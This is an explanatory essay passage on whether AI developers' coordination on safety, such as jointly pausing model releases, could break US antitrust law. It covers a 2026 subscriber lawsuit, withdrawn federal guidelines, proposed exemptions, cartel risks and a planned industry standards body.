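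Good intentions might not protect developers from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", which assumes that competition produces better results. Felstead suggests that judges might treat AI differently, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from a developer. But a developer would have to risk years in court to find out, and a plaintiff who wins can collect three times the damage.

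In its Charter, OpenAI promises that if a careful project comes close to building AI as capable as people before OpenAI does, it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Felstead writes that OpenAI could lawfully stop competing, because a company can always decide by itself to compete less. Assisting the other project would presumably need its consent, and the two companies would then have an agreement that limits competition.

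A lawsuit is already testing what counts as an agreement. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies' leaders agreed to slow down when, on September 12, Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay on pacing (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs say slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

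Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules. American law generally lets competitors lobby together, even for rules that would reduce competition. The plaintiffs' case is difficult because courts require more than similar behaviour to prove an agreement. Four executives who praised the same essay on the same day may only share an opinion, and OpenAI's one specific promise that day was to admit evaluators. The case would be much stronger if private messages showed that the companies had agreed to delay particular models.

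### Guidance or an exemption?

Until recently, companies could consult official guidelines on working with competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, published them in 2000. Under the guidelines, the agencies presumed that a collaboration was lawful if its members had no more than 20% of the market, or if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it. The leading AI developers would rarely have qualified, but they could have seen how officials would reason.

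The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and later opened a public inquiry into what should replace them. Several respondents asked for protection for AI safety work. Felstead wants new guidelines to specify when officials would judge a pause under the rule of reason. But guidelines would not stop private lawsuits, and a new administration could change them.

Developers can also describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would object. Its reply, called a business review letter, gives them some reassurance without a new law. But a reply about delaying a frontier model would be worthless if it took six months, because these models quickly lose customers to newer ones.

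Congress could go further and exempt safety cooperation from antitrust law. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an effort to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill. Claims Journal reported that the Banks and Schiff proposal was already part of that bill, but that Congress was unlikely to pass any AI legislation before the end of the year. An exemption for sharing information would not by itself allow developers to agree on a pause.

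A 1993 law requires courts to judge joint research by the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss if the companies notify the government. The law excludes agreements that restrict sales, but Felstead suggests that Congress could add an exception for short pauses that respond to a specific danger and that officials can review.

Developers disagree about how much antitrust protection they need. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, agrees with Altman that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Amodei and Altman may partly be talking about different kinds of cooperation. OpenAI can send a jailbreak warning to Anthropic without a waiver, but the two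 companies could not promise each other to delay a model without legal risk.

### Could safety become cover for a cartel?

Competitors can profit from slowing their releases together even when their models are harmless. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, cartel members released new versions less often than competing developers did. If two real developers released less often, customers could not easily tell whether the developers were protecting the public or their own profits.

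In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of competition experts whether developers need special protection to coordinate on releasing new abilities more slowly. Most opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One warned of a long history of companies "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another objected to letting competition officials weigh safety against harm to competition, arguing that such judgements are beyond their expertise and could lead them to consider many other social and economic goals in the same way. The Chamber is a business lobby and quoted the experts anonymously, so the responses are more useful for their arguments than as a measure of opinion.

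Safety standards can also keep out new competitors. Suppose a group of leading developers requires a $20 million audit of every frontier model. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on an audit, while a startup with $100 million would spend 20%. The audit might be worth having anyway, but the large developers would gain from it even if it made nobody safer. A group could reduce this problem by charging smaller companies less and letting outsiders help set the standards. It could also limit pauses to models that fail a published test and let someone without a competing product decide when a pause ends.

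Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may soon have to deal with these objections in practice. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to create a safety standards body without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies reportedly modelled it on FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

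FINRA, however, works under a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves its rules. Askell and colleagues report that experts generally consider the American nuclear industry's safety body more successful than the chemical industry's, possibly because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear body and punish companies that ignore it. Government supervision would also make the planned AI body harder to use as a cartel, since its members could not change the rules whenever a delay suited them.
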